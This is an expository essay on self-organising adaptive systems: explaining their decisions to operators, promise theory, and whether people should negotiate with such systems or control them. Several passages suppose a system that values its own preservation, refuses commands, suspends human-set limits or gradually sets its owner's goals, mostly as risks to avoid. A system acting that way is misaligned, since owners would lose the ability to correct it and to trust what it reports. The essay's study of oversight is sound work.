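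A table of this kind may be wrong under conditions other than those in which it was compiled. If the same population then produces a different number of clusters, nothing in the emergent version detects the error. A user has to notice it, or the designers have to add an observer to the system. Dittrich and Kreyssig themselves suggest such combinations.

### Stable patterns that nobody wanted

Designers can also steer the parts through their surroundings. *Engineering hierarchical complex systems* (Morvan, Dupont and colleagues, 2012) describes factory vehicles that follow simulated force fields. Workshops emit attracting fields to bring in the products they need to process, and each vehicle emits a repelling field that keeps the others at a distance. Nobody plans the routes, but designers can redirect the vehicles by changing a workshop's field.

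In this design, a group of vehicles can reach a position where the attractions and repulsions balance. Every small move is then worse under their rules than staying put, so the vehicles stop and block each other even though each is following its rule correctly. Better rules can make these deadlocks rarer but do not eliminate them. Morvan and colleagues therefore add a higher level, a small observer/controller that acts only when it detects a deadlock, temporarily restricting which fields the vehicles sense and emit. The designers identify possible deadlocks by simulating the system, so the higher level may not detect one that never appeared in simulation.

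Gershenson's lights had a similar fault. In very dense traffic, a platoon waiting at a red light could stretch back across the previous junction and block the cars there. The platoon was still too short for the rule to split, so the blockage lasted until more cars arrived.

### Engineering and autonomy

All these methods depend on knowing which local rule or reward will produce the desired overall effect. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this the inverse problem and says that most sciences of collective behaviour study the forward problem of what a given set of rules will do. It surveys earlier attempts to breed rules for cellular automata, which are grids of simple cells that update according to their neighbours' states. These attempts had little success, even on tasks that other kinds of system learn easily. Gershenson found the first traffic-light rule through a programming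 error and the third by misunderstanding a colleague's suggestion.

Fromm, in *On Engineering and Emergence*, argues that the trouble is inherent, because "engineering and autonomy interfere with each other". Engineering means putting together parts with known functions for a known purpose, but an autonomous part can change its function, as an ant may switch from nest builder to soldier. The more freely a part can act, the harder it is to guarantee what it will contribute, and it may even work against the system. Top-down design fails because the interactions have unpredictable results, and purely bottom-up design fails because there are too many possible rules to try.

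Fromm proposes treating the system as a scientist treats nature. The designer starts from the desired overall behaviour, guesses which local roles and rules might produce it, predicts the result, runs a simulation and revises the guess. Edgar Codd worked this way when he designed a self-reproducing cellular automaton with eight states per cell, compared with 29 in John von Neumann's. Codd defined the rules a few at a time, tested them on a computer, and backtracked whenever a rule had bad consequences. An evolutionary program can search for rules without a person, but people may not understand the rule it finds, which makes it harder to correct later.

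Fromm admits that the method relies on human creativity and does not guarantee that a solution exists. Designers using it can hope to predict what kinds of pattern will appear, but not exactly when or where. That may be enough to decide what to monitor, but not to prove that a system will stay within a required limit.

Gershenson developed the traffic lights by much the same method, through repeated rounds of modelling and simulation, which counters the claim that engineering and autonomy cannot be combined. But simulation shows only what happens in the simulated world. In Gershenson's first model, cars that left one edge of the grid reappeared at the opposite edge, and the lights sometimes synchronised so well that no car had to stop. That no longer happened once cars could turn or leave the grid.

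## How a system can explain its state and plans to people

An evolutionary program can find a control rule that works but that no engineer understands. A system is even harder to understand if it keeps forming its own rules and categories after it enters service.

Suppose a robot car is practising football in a sports hall, and its shots keep drifting to the right in one corner. Its learning program groups these occasions under a new internal symbol, G17, and the car then aims further left whenever G17 applies and scores more often. But an engineer who finds G17 in the log cannot tell whether it stands for a draught, a slope in the floor or a worn wheel, which each need a different remedy. The engineer can switch the car off or stop it from using G17, but cannot sensibly correct G17 without knowing what it means.

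A system might discover influences for itself, such as a breeze at robot football practice (Bellman 2016, *Organizer's Corner*). Bellman and colleagues argued in 2008 that such a system must convey the meaning of its symbols to people, who otherwise cannot monitor what it is doing or predict what it will do next. They compare this to describing symptoms to a doctor, which is hard even though patient and doctor have the same kind of body, something an engineered system does not share with its users.

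Tomforde and colleagues list "self-explaining" among the properties of an organic system. Such a system should be able to give reasons for its decisions on request. It should also ask for help, often when it has to balance several objectives.

### Self-monitoring and reflection

A thermostat monitors temperature and responds to it, but it contains no description of itself. Nothing in it records that the heater takes ten minutes to warm up or that the sensor reads too high in direct sunlight.

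Bellman and colleagues use the computer scientist Pattie Maes's definition of reflection, "the process of reasoning about and/or acting upon oneself". In practice, this requires descriptions of the system's own resources that its programs can read, including each resource's limitations and the conditions it needs. A reflective heating controller could infer that its sensor is unreliable on a sunny afternoon, switch to another one and report why.

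Most adaptive systems keep their description of themselves separate from the program that does the work. The two can disagree, so an explanation drawn from the description may be wrong. In *System Development at Run Time* (2015), Landauer and Bellman proposed "self-modelling" systems, which produce their behaviour by interpreting the description. Changing the description therefore changes the behaviour, and an explanation drawn from it at least starts from what the system runs.

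*Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems* (Fields, Glazebrook and Levin, 2024) proves that any physical system is severely limited in how far it can observe, represent or control itself. Landauer and Bellman's descriptions go only to the level of detail that the engineers choose.

### Wrappings

Landauer and Bellman build reflective software with a method they call Wrappings. In an ordinary program, code that finds the distance to a ball calls a particular function by name. In a Wrappings program, the code poses a *problem*, "find the distance to the ball", without naming what should solve it. Anything that might solve it, such as a program or a source of data, is a *resource*.

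A *knowledge base* connects problems to resources. Its entries describe how to use each resource, and whether, when and why to use it in a given context. Programs called *problem managers* read these entries and apply the resources. Problem managers are also resources with their own entries, so engineers can replace any part of the system, including the programs that choose which resources to use.

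Suppose the robot car has a camera, an ultrasound sensor and an infrared sensor, and the hall is dark. A request then goes through these steps:

1. **Find context.** A simple loop, the coordination manager, establishes the circumstances, including the darkness.
2. **Pose problem.** The game-playing program requests the distance to the ball. A person could pose the same problem.
3. **Match resources.** A planner, the study manager, finds three resources whose entries mention measuring distance.
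4. **Resolve resources.** The camera's entry requires good light, so the study manager eliminates it.
5. **Select resource.** Of the two that remain, it picks ultrasound, because the entry recommends it for a ball more than a metre away.
6. **Adapt resource.** It sets the direction in which the sensor should point.
7. **Advise poser.** It reports which resource it has chosen and how it has set it up.
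8. **Apply resource.** The sensor returns a distance of 1.8 metres.
9. **Assess results.** The study manager checks whether the measurement succeeded. If there was no echo, it could try infrared.
10. **Assimilate results.** The coordination manager adds the distance to the context and takes the next problem.

The "advise poser" step is the most useful for human control because the system reports before it acts. If the poser is a person and the engineers add a pause, that person can object in time. In *Autonomous Computational Partners*, Landauer (2024) also wants the system to keep a fuller "audit trail" of what it did and did not do, why, and what the alternatives would have led to. In the example, the trail would record that the system rejected the camera because it was dark.

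Developers write the entries in the knowledge base; the system does not infer them. "Too dark for the camera" is therefore a reason that a person wrote in advance. Such reasons are easy to read, but if someone later fits a camera that works in the dark, the system will keep giving the old reason. The record also does not cover what happens inside each resource. If the camera's program is a neural network, the record can show why the system chose the camera, but not why the network mistook a red shoe for the ball.

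### Little languages

When developers write entries, they use their own vocabulary, which has no word for G17. Bellman and colleagues therefore want the system to develop its own notations. They do not believe any single modelling language can describe everything important about a complex environment, so they would use Wrappings to connect many small ones, which they call "little languages".

The developers supply the first notation. The system uses it to record what it observes, then judges whether the notation is adequate. If it is not, the system changes it or invents another. The system then starts recording again. Imagine that the car's original notation describes each shot by its distance, angle and strength. Shots in one corner keep missing, although shots with the same description succeed elsewhere. The notation cannot express how these shots differ, which is evidence that it lacks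 a term. The system finds that the misses share a location and adds a symbol for it. It may then rewrite its older records with the new symbol.

Bellman and colleagues use the term "model-deficiency analysis" for the search for places where a system's behaviour does not match its goals. The goals go through a similar cycle, except that the system changes them based on what it negotiates with its developers.

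Operators' knowledge of the notation can go out of date with each revision, so the system also has to report what it changed. It cannot always define a new symbol in the old notation, because the old notation was inadequate without it. But it could show people 40 shots where G17 applies and 40 where it does not, and somebody might recognise the draught. Bellman's 2016 talk includes a human parallel, in which people learn words for their own states from others, as when someone tells a child "you're just tired".

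### Does a system get stuck?

Landauer and Bellman also argue that a system in a sufficiently complex environment must eventually change its notation, however good it was at first. Their "get-stuck" theorems rest on a count, which Landauer (2016), in *Self-Aware Systems NEED Models at Run-Time*, summarises. A notation has only so many expressions of a given size. With b symbols there are b^L strings of length L, so giving each of N situations its own string of that length requires

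b^L ≥ N, or L ≥ log_b N

As the system has to tell more situations apart, its expressions get longer. Bellman and colleagues argue that they eventually become too long to process in time, and conclude that "the only way out is to change the symbol system".

The count is correct, but logarithms grow slowly. With ten symbols, a million situations need strings of six symbols, and a trillion need only 12. Any computer can handle strings that short, so something else has to grow much faster.

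The length of the description a system needs may depend on how many situations it must distinguish. With an alphabet of ten symbols, a system can identify any combination of 100 independent yes-or-no features, about 10³⁰ in all, using a string of 31 symbols. A system that must distinguish every possible history needs a string that keeps growing. If any of ten events can happen each second, the string grows by one symbol a second, or 86,400 a day, without limit.

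Processing time may also grow faster than length. Going from 20 symbols to 40 doubles the time if it is proportional to length, but multiplies it by about a million if each additional symbol doubles it. Such rapid growth is a risk for the notations that Bellman and colleagues have in mind, which can be as powerful as context-sensitive grammars. No known method analyses these grammars quickly in every case.

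Memory is probably a more common obstacle. A six-digit label is useless without a table entry that defines it, and a million labels need a million entries. The system can avoid the table by building descriptions from meaningful parts, but these descriptions are usually longer than the minimum in the formula.

A system gets stuck only if it has to keep making new distinctions, these come to need more computation or memory than its hardware can provide, and it cannot wait longer for an answer. Adding symbols does not help by itself. With 100 symbols instead of ten, a trillion situations need strings of six symbols rather than 12, but each symbol takes twice as many bits to store, so the total is still about 40 bits. A new notation helps if it gives short names to common combinations or drops distinctions that no longer matter. Landauer proposes both, including "constructive forgetting", in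 which the system merges or removes terms. By 2024 Landauer granted that changing the symbol system does not remove the problem but "just pushes it farther away", which might be enough for a given application.

When a system discards details, the people in charge can lose information they need. If a car merges "slow because of a slope" and "slow because of a weak battery" into "slow", nobody can find out afterwards which it was. Engineers should therefore make sure the system keeps any distinction on which a limit or a human decision depends.

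### What Landauer and Bellman have built

By 2008 the practical results were modest. Bellman and colleagues reported a Wrappings system with 48 resources that evaluated how new technology would affect a system for managing and rapidly responding to situations. They had also built programs that modelled some of their own behaviour, and a word-identification program that created its own symbols but was not reflective. Some of their systems could re-express their own descriptions, but not yet the processes that carried out the work. The researchers thought the hardest part was connecting symbols to the things they stand for, and reduced this problem by having designers choose the first symbols.

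Later they tested Wrappings on a fleet of toy cars at California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, under Phyllis Nelson's direction. The cars have deliberately different sensors, speeds and turning abilities, and they play tag, follow the leader, practise football and push a box to a goal together. Each car learns about itself by filling in a template of values, such as its speed uphill. But the designers choose what the template includes, and Bellman described discovering a new parameter, such as the breeze, as something the group could work out in theory. Learning values for categories that people chose is useful, but it is much easier than explaining a category that the car formed itself.

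In 2024 Landauer was still developing experiments for the more ambitious design, in which systems invent notations and explain them to their operators. The case for this design therefore rests mainly on argument.

### Explaining learned decisions

Other researchers have studied the narrower problem of explaining the decisions of an adaptive system that uses reinforcement learning. Such a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and gradually learns to favour the actions that lead to higher total rewards. If the system stores what it has learned in a neural network, nobody can read the reasons for its decisions from the network's parameters.

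Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2023), in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems*, tested a dashboard called XRL-DINE on this problem. It splits the reward into separate channels and trains a sub-agent for each. Their example is a simulated web service that can add or remove servers and show more or less optional content, with channels for user satisfaction, revenue and running costs. The system adds up the channels' scores for each action and takes the action with the highest total. To make the actions easier to compare, the dashboard can subtract each channel's score for its worst action from all of that channel's scores. The scores below are invented but follow the pattern of one decision analysed in the study.

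| Action | User satisfaction | Revenue | Running costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 8 | 1 | 2 | 11 |
| Add a server | 7 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Remove a server | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

User satisfaction contributes most to the winning total, but running costs determine the outcome. Without the running costs column, adding a server would win by 10 to 9. An engineer who thinks the service needs another server therefore knows to check the weight on running costs.

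To test whether engineers could use the dashboard, Metzger and colleagues gave 54 of them eight single-choice tasks, such as identifying why the system made a decision or which goal an alternative would have served. They used no control group, arguing that people without the dashboard could only guess. But guesses can be correct, and general knowledge of web services might help, so a good score would not show how much the dashboard contributed. In the journal version of the study, published under the same title, Metzger, Laufer and colleagues (2024) instead divided 73 engineers into groups with and without the dashboard, and also asked how confident they were in their answers. Confidence matters because an explanation that makes people surer without making them more accurate could do harm.

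A controlled experiment with 124 non-experts gives some reason for caution about reward charts. Participants watched a learned agent play a simple strategy game. Some saw bars for the types of reward it predicted, some saw a map of the parts of the game that most influenced it, some saw both, and some saw neither. Only the group that saw both showed a statistically significant improvement in understanding over the group that saw neither. The researchers later suggested that people may struggle to form a coherent picture of such an agent because the agent has no coherent model itself. If so, this supports Landauer and Bellman's preference for building systems from explicit models rather than adding explanations afterwards.

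Many proposed explanations have never been tested with people. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found user studies in only 12 of 49 papers, and some of those studies did not fully show whether the explanations were useful. People may believe that an explanation helped them when it did not, or when it was inaccurate. The studies can also be small. *Decisions that Explain Themselves* (2022) tested ordinary-language explanations of a learned agent's decisions with 14 participants, half of them developers and half end users.

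### Asking "what if?"

An operator may want to know what would have made the system act differently. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026) describe EARL, a software library that answers such questions with counterfactuals, which are similar situations in which the system would have chosen another action. They applied it to a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations, where a learned agent moves up to ten bikes at a time to prevent shortages. If the agent sends bikes from station 2 to station 4, an explanation might be that it would have sent them elsewhere if station 4 had been fuller.

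One of the library's methods searches forward for events that could still change the decision. Another searches backward for earlier actions that would have led to a different decision. An operator who wants to influence the system's plans needs the first method, while someone investigating a mistake needs the second.

Gajcin and colleagues tested four methods on 100 situations where the choice of action mattered a lot, and each produced an explanation for 99 per cent of them. The fastest, a neural network, took less than a millisecond once trained, but 18 per cent of its counterfactuals were impossible, such as a station holding more bikes than it had room for. The other three methods search through states the simulation can reach. They produced no impossible counterfactuals but took between 35 seconds and just over three minutes per explanation. That delay may be acceptable for a decision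 about bikes, but not for an operator who has to stop a bad action within seconds.

These scores come from automatic measures, so they do not show whether an operator would understand the scheme better. Gajcin and colleagues cite earlier controlled studies in which counterfactuals improved people's understanding of learned agents, but say researchers had applied counterfactuals only in simplified settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

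### Language models as interpreters

Charts and lists of values suit specialists. A seminar report, *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), describes a self-learning system that stores an explanation of each decision in a form that experts can read. The report leaves text explanations for everyone else to future work, but language models can now write them.

*Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) surveys how generative AI models could help people supervise adaptive systems. A model could explain code, logs or a decision-making model in ordinary language, draw charts on request, and infer a user's preferences from feedback. It could also show the intermediate steps of a plan and the effects of a proposed change, so that a person can correct them. These are potential uses, and it remains unclear whether the explanations would match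 the actual reasons for the system's behaviour.

How accurately a language model can explain a system's decisions depends heavily on the information it receives. If it receives a Wrappings audit trail or the scores from a dashboard like XRL-DINE, the reasons are already there and the model only has to translate them accurately. Metzger and colleagues say that nobody can deduce the internal decision-making of a realistic learned agent from only a log of situations, actions and rewards. A language model has the same problem, but it can still write a plausible account, and an operator may not notice that it is a guess. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* warns against substituting such rationalisations for explanations.

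Li and colleagues also describe language models that do the analysis and planning themselves. If someone asks such a model why it chose a plan, the same network generates the answer, which may or may not describe what led to that choice.

Engineers can test an explanation by replaying the decision with the stated reason changed. If a language model's explanation is that the web service kept its servers because traffic was light, they can replay the decision with heavy traffic and everything else the same. If the service still keeps its servers, light traffic was not necessary for the decision, and the explanation is at best incomplete. This test, like the difference rewards for firefighting units, needs a simulator that can return to the moment of the decision. Gajcin and colleagues had to add this feature to their bike simulation.

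## The argument for negotiation in place of fixed control

An operator who understands a system's decision may still disagree with it. Under fixed control, the operator then changes a setting, and the system responds in a way engineers worked out beforehand. Bellman and colleagues argue that people should instead deal with a self-organising system largely by negotiation, in which each side makes proposals and supplies information, and either may give up its first position.

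In a warehouse where robots form their own teams, a manager might want every order loaded by 6 p.m. Under fixed control, the manager would set a higher speed. In a negotiation, the fleet's planning program might report that two robots' motors overheat at that speed, and propose 6.40 p.m. The manager might answer that a local rule forbids loading after 6.30, and ask which orders the fleet would have to leave until morning. Neither side started with all the information the final plan required.

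### Four premises

Bellman and colleagues do not set out their case as a formal argument, but their chapter contains four premises that support it:

1. A self-organising system is partly its own designer. It changes its structure while running, so the original plans no longer fully describe it.
2. The system has local knowledge and requirements that its owners lack, such as which motors are overheating.
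3. Reports and commands take time, so the system has to make some decisions itself.
4. Only people know the legal, political, social and moral context, such as the rule about late loading.

They conclude that people and the system should share control, and that negotiation will be "one of the chief modes of interaction" between them. This wording leaves room for other modes, such as preventing some behaviour outright.

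Bellman and colleagues use an experiment by the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler to illustrate how much a system's own abilities matter. Apes had to reach a banana by joining sections of a pole. Köhler expected them to knock the banana down, but they used the pole to vault up to it. He had not thought of this because he was not light or agile enough to do it himself. For the same reason, a machine's designers may overlook some of what it can do.

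The example for the third premise is the crayfish, which flips its tail 10 milliseconds after a threat while a slower process works out where to swim. A machine that had to consult a person first would react too late. This need for speed justifies some autonomy, but it does not by itself justify negotiation, since a thermostat also acts without waiting for instructions.

The second premise carries the most weight. If the owners knew everything the system knew, and it had no requirements they had overlooked, they could work out the best plan themselves and order it. A counter-proposal would tell them nothing new. Dropping one of the other premises does less damage:

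- **Without the first,** engineers could decide in advance what the system must report, but people might still revise their plans after reading the reports.
- **Without the third,** owners would have time to make every decision, but they would still need the system's information.
- **Without the fourth,** the system could weigh everything itself. That would be a reason to hand decisions over to it, and fixed control would look no better than before.

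Even the second premise does not fully justify negotiation. If owners only lack information, the system can report it and leave the decision to them. A manager who learns about the motors can choose a new deadline without bargaining. The argument is stronger if the system cannot report everything relevant, and Bellman and colleagues do think complex states are hard to describe. A proposal of 6.40 p.m. condenses thousands of readings from batteries, motors and routes into something the manager can use. Negotiation then lets each side act on information that the other could not fully report.

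### Promise theory

Mark Burgess came to a similar view through work on data centres, where autonomous programs called CFEngine agents have maintained computers since 1993. Burgess proposed promise theory in 2004 to describe how such agents cooperate. *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (Burgess, 2026) gives its basic rule as "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." An agent can be a program, a machine, a person or a cell. A promise declares what the agent intends to do, and according to *Quantitative Promise Theory* (2026) it is neither a guarantee nor an obligation.

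One agent can influence another only if the first promises to offer something and the second promises to accept it. If the offer is b₁ and the acceptance is b₂, the influence is their overlap:

b = b₁ ∩ b₂

Suppose the warehouse's planning program may send a robot any speed from 1 to 3 metres per second, but the robot accepts only speeds up to 2. The program can then influence the robot's speed only between 1 and 2. Burgess calls an attempt to force acceptance an "imposition" and compares it to throwing a ball, without arranging it first, to someone who may not be looking and has no particular reason to catch it. Burgess therefore gives the receiving agent the final say over the outcome, a rule called the Downstream Principle.

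Burgess and Fagernes make the same point in *Laws of Human-Computer Behaviour and Collective Organization*, where they say that people can manage a system only if it is "both willing and able". "Willing" need not imply desire. Burgess denies that agency requires free will, and attributes agency to anything whose behaviour outside influences cannot fully determine. A robot is willing to stop if its program accepts the stop command. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly describes the basic rule as a limit on what an agent can cause, not a decision to hold back.

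Burgess accepts that restarting an unresponsive component, as many engineers would suggest, may work for a single promise. In a network where timing matters, however, one missed signal can change everything that happens afterwards. By the time a robot has restarted, the others may have formed new teams without it. Burgess and Fagernes also consider the objection that owners want enforcement, and reply that "wanting and having are two different things".

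That reply is convincing for a system that belongs to someone else, but less so for a machine that its owner designed. Promise theory concludes that influence needs an agent's acceptance because it assumes from the outset that agents cannot be coerced from outside. But an engineer can program a robot to accept every stop command, or fit a switch that cuts the power whatever the program does. The theory is more useful as a practical warning that a command has no effect unless somebody has built in the means to receive and obey it, and that a system that reorganises itself could lose those means.

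Promise theory also leaves room for hierarchy. An agent may promise to follow a leader's orders, and Burgess and Fagernes argue that agents have an economic reason to do so. If 26 agents all coordinate with one another directly, they need 26 × 25 = 650 promises. If they coordinate through a single hub, they need 50, but the hub has to deal with everyone. Burgess and Fagernes balance these burdens with a simple cost formula:

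cost = αk² + (N − 1)/k

N is the number of agents, k is the average number of links per agent, and α is how burdensome links are compared with delays. With 26 agents and α at 0.1, the formula gives a combined burden of 25.1 for one link per agent, 7.5 for five and 63.5 for 25. Five gives the lowest burden, which suggests several small groups with coordinators. The value of α is arbitrary, so the exact number means little, but the formula shows how a chain of command could arise among agents that are free to refuse one.

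### Systems without a common owner

A third argument concerns systems that affect one another although nobody designed them as a whole. A city's traffic signals, a bus company's dispatching program and a network of car chargers might all influence the same streets. In *Interwoven Systems*, Bellman, Tomforde and Würtz point out that coordinating such systems requires up-to-date knowledge of each one's goals, resources and circumstances, which they think an external master controller could not feasibly supply. They write that an interwoven system is "less like a body and more like a community", and so needs negotiation, trust and social policies.

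This argument depends on nobody having all the knowledge and nobody having authority over all the parts. The lack of authority makes negotiation unavoidable, because the bus company cannot give orders to the city's signals even if it knows exactly what they should do. But a company that owns all the robots in its warehouse does have authority over them, so the argument supports negotiation between systems with different owners much more strongly than negotiation between a system and its owner.

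Negotiation can also produce poor results. Bellman, Botev and colleagues (2021), in *Self-improving System Integration*, warn that each system makes trade-offs from partial information and a local point of view. A third party might find a better solution than two negotiating systems, though it too would lack full information and control. Bellman and colleagues therefore allow for mediation where the systems' own negotiations do not benefit the whole. Their research programme aims to keep people out of the loop, so the negotiations would take place mainly among machines.

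### Is adaptive control enough?

Control engineers might object that they already have methods for uncertain conditions that don't require negotiation. A robust controller has fixed settings that work across a specified range of conditions, such as outdoor temperatures from −10°C to 20°C for a heater. An adaptive controller changes its settings as it learns, for example, how quickly a room loses heat.

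Bellman and colleagues reply that classic adaptive control selects from a "possibility space", the set of changes the system can make, whereas they want systems that also enlarge this space. They compare ordinary variation to the volume and tuning knobs on a stereo. An adaptive heater can adjust its own settings very well, but it will not discover that closing a door would save more energy unless someone gave it a way to represent doors.

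A system can be unpredictable and still be controllable. Researchers used a drug to make tissue from a rabbit's heart beat irregularly, then restored a regular beat with small electrical stimuli, which they timed using chaos theory. The tissue's extreme sensitivity made it easier to control. The difficulty for control engineers is that a system's structure can change, which can invalidate the model a controller relies on. *A Hybrid Approach Combining Control Theory and AI for Engineering Self-Adaptive Systems* (2020) acknowledges that under high uncertainty such a model needs "constant evolution".

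Control methods have also become more flexible. Gerasimou and colleagues describe controllers that learn new models while running, and even adjust which goals they pursue, while keeping the guarantees people have asked for. Organic Traffic Control creates new signal plans in a simulator without consulting anyone. So a system can gain new actions without negotiating. Negotiation becomes useful when a new possibility raises a question about what the owners want. If the system finds a plan that shortens the average delay by making pedestrians wait longer, engineers can't decide whether to accept it by improving the controller's model.

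### Can a machine have interests?

Negotiating parties normally want different things, but a machine has only the interests someone gives it. Bellman and colleagues partly answer this objection by saying that their talk of purposes and goals implies nothing about consciousness. A system must represent goals, explicitly or implicitly, to evaluate the results of its actions. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach to companies, which can set goals without having experiences.

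But the objection does affect what the negotiation is about. A robot needs to recharge only because its owner wants it to work tomorrow. When the planning program proposes a charging break and the manager asks for faster loading, both requests serve the same owner's aims. Negotiating can still be useful, much as a company benefits when its maintenance department argues against its sales department. The shared owner also means that overriding the robot's need to recharge does the robot no injustice. The owner accepts a loss, and needs an honest estimate of its size.

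Engineers should therefore be careful about which requirements they build in. If they give a system's preservation a high value for its own sake, they set the system against its owner. It is safer to derive each requirement from something the owner wants and to record the connection so that people can check it.

### The power to refuse

A party that must accept every demand is not really negotiating. In promise theory, an agent's autonomy lets it refuse an offer or accept only part of it. An engineered system can do this only if its designers allow it, and they may have good reasons not to. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* also lets every agent judge for itself whether another has kept a promise, so an owner and a machine could disagree about whether the machine had done what it agreed to.

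Supporters of promise theory reply that taking away an agent's power to refuse would not make it obey. *A static theory of promises* (2008) describes obligations as a far from reliable way to ensure compliance. *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (2014) adds that imposing an obligation may impair an agent's autonomy, though it concedes that this depends on a debatable idea of what an obligation is. The point about reliability matters more for machines, because an owner may be happy to impair a machine's autonomy if it then obeys.

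Engineers already build machines that can refuse instructions. The self-organising car described earlier rejects a software update that would make its programs miss their deadlines. This enforces a condition that people chose, without letting the car influence what the condition should be. Designers can also let machines refuse or object to instructions on specific grounds. A robot might refuse a speed that its motors cannot reach, and object to one that would wear them heavily. The manager could overrule the objection but not the refusal.

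The overruled objection counts as negotiation if the term requires only that either side's first position can change, and if the manager sometimes changes plans in response to such objections. It does not count under a stricter definition, in which each side must be able to block an agreement. Four of the practical benefits do not depend on a veto: the manager learns about the wear, sees an alternative, can correct a mistaken assumption and leaves a record of the choice.

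### Short-term costs and long-term aims

Negotiation could strengthen the bias towards immediate costs that Bellman and colleagues warn about. Suppose a daily stock check costs £5 in energy, and a month of 30 checks prevents a loss of £300. A program that plans only one day ahead counts a cost of £5 and no benefit, so it proposes skipping the check every morning. Each proposal is reasonable on the figures the manager sees that day, but a manager who accepts them all saves £150 over the month and loses £300.

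The reply is that fixed control doesn't remove the bias. A self-organising fleet could assign fewer and fewer robots to stock checks without ever proposing to end the checks, and a manager who only sent commands might not notice. If the fleet had to propose the change, the manager would at least see the choice. Chin and colleagues list conflicts between short-term and long-term goals among the ways people lose control, and trace some of these conflicts to goals that nobody stated clearly enough to compare.

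However, this reply works only if the proposal includes its long-term effects, and the system may be the only source of that information. Owners can require the system to calculate costs over a period they choose, or remove the stock check from negotiation, but both remedies rely on something the owners fix in advance.

### Ultimate control

Tomforde and colleagues insist that the user "must always keep the ultimate control", even without taking part in detailed decisions. This seems to conflict with treating the system as a negotiating partner. Bellman and colleagues would reply that they also want the system tethered to people, and that it would change its goals only by negotiating with its developers.

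The 2008 argument gives no rule for cases where the two sides fail to agree. Tomforde and colleagues' requirement that the user decides supplies one. Adding it barely weakens the argument, because none of the four premises implies that the system should have the final say. They show only that people who use their authority without considering the system's input are likely to make worse decisions.

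Whether negotiation is an alternative to control or a form of it depends on what "control" means. Chin and colleagues define it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them when success is not guaranteed. By this definition, negotiation can increase control even though it involves giving fewer orders. A manager who negotiates a realistic deadline and meets it is in control, while one who dictates a speed that burns out two motors and misses the deadline is not.

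Chin and colleagues give the example of a delivery company that directs its drivers without steering the trucks. It sets routes and schedules, and might offer a bonus for reaching a delivery target, so that drivers who pursue their own goals also serve the company's. Some social theorists prefer to call such indirect influence "attunement" and regard control of complex systems as a fantasy. Chin and colleagues consider this largely a difference of framing, because the mechanisms are much the same.

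Engineers have built a kind of negotiation into control laws. *Modulation of Control Authority in Adaptive Haptic Shared Control Paradigms* (2020) examines cars in which a driver and an automatic system both apply force to the steering wheel. If their steering conflicts and the automation's settings are fixed to match the driver's, the forces cancel out and the wheel hardly turns. Automation that adapts its settings reduces the conflict, but it does not necessarily give the driver more control, because in this mode the adaptive system acts as an autopilot.

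Chin and colleagues' definition also shows how negotiation can fail without open conflict. Suppose the fleet proposes a deadline of 6.40 p.m. one week, 7.15 the next and 8 p.m. the week after, and the manager always agrees. The fleet meets every deadline, so the manager appears to achieve goals reliably, but the fleet is now setting them. To detect this, the manager would have to keep a record of the original goals and compare the agreed ones with them over time.

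### Fixed or negotiable limits

The proposal to replace fixed control with negotiation has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, people and the system negotiate goals and plans within limits that people have fixed. On the strong reading, they can negotiate the limits too.

The sources support both readings. Bellman, Tomforde and Würtz write that global constraints on behaviour "must be enforceable", which fits the weak reading. But they also allow either users or the system itself to change goals during operation. Their example is a traffic system that normally minimises average waiting time but, when the roads are overfull, switches to clearing as many vehicles as quickly as possible. *The Runtime Dimension of Ethics in Self-Adaptive Systems* (Autili, Memon and Filippone, 2026) goes further towards the strong reading, proposing negotiation over ethical preferences in place of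 fixed ethical rules.

The traffic example doesn't need the strong reading. A city could approve both goals in advance and let the signals choose between them, while keeping a fixed minimum time for pedestrians to cross. The strong reading would let the signals negotiate that minimum too, so it would no longer be a limit in the ordinary sense.

The strong reading is most persuasive when a limit turns out to be harmful. During a flood, a rule written to protect pedestrians might hold up an evacuation on streets where nobody is walking. As in the first three premises, the engineers did not foresee this, the system has the relevant readings, and there may be no time to ask anyone. The fourth premise counts against the strong reading, since the system may not know why the rule exists or whom else it protects. A sensor that registers no pedestrians could also be broken.

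A system could instead be allowed to propose changing a limit but not to suspend it. The signals would report that the crossing time was delaying the evacuation and propose a shorter one, but the old limit would apply until an authorised person agreed. Where waiting for approval would take too long, engineers could write emergency exceptions beforehand, with their own conditions and an expiry time. Some harmful limits would still stay in force too long, but for most systems that is probably a smaller risk than letting a machine with incomplete knowledge of the law and of people's needs decide which limits apply to it.

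## How people and a system can agree on goals during operation

A system that may propose changes to its goals but not make them alone needs a procedure for reaching agreement with people. Bellman and colleagues sketched one in 2008. Developers supply the first goals, and the system uses its models to pursue them. While pursuing them, it checks whether the goals are adequate and consistent with one another. If they are not, it changes or replaces them "according to the results of negotiations with developers" and repeats the cycle.

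The system may create goals as well as inherit them, so it can take the initiative. But it has less freedom with goals than with its notations, which it may revise on its own. This makes sense because a system with a wrong goal may be very effective at doing something nobody wants, whereas a poor notation makes it work less well. The sketch leaves out how the negotiation proceeds, including who makes the first offer and which goal applies until the two sides agree.

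### A negotiation over delay and energy

Suppose the operator of remote-controlled cranes in a harbour shares a mobile network with other users, who pay part of its energy bill. The operator wants commands to reach the cranes quickly. The other users want to save energy, and a representative speaks for them. A program manages the network. A negotiation might go like this:

1. **Request.** The operator asks for a delay of at most 20 milliseconds.
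2. **Feasibility check.** The program finds that the network can do this, but only by using 130 units of energy an hour, far more than the other users want to pay for.
3. **Counter-proposal.** The program reports the problem and offers 25 milliseconds for 110 units or 30 milliseconds for 95.
4. **Acceptance or revision.** The operator and the representative compare the options. They can accept one or ask for others.
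5. **Record.** The program stores the agreed goal, the rejected options, the reasons, and the assumptions behind the choice, such as how much energy each option needs.
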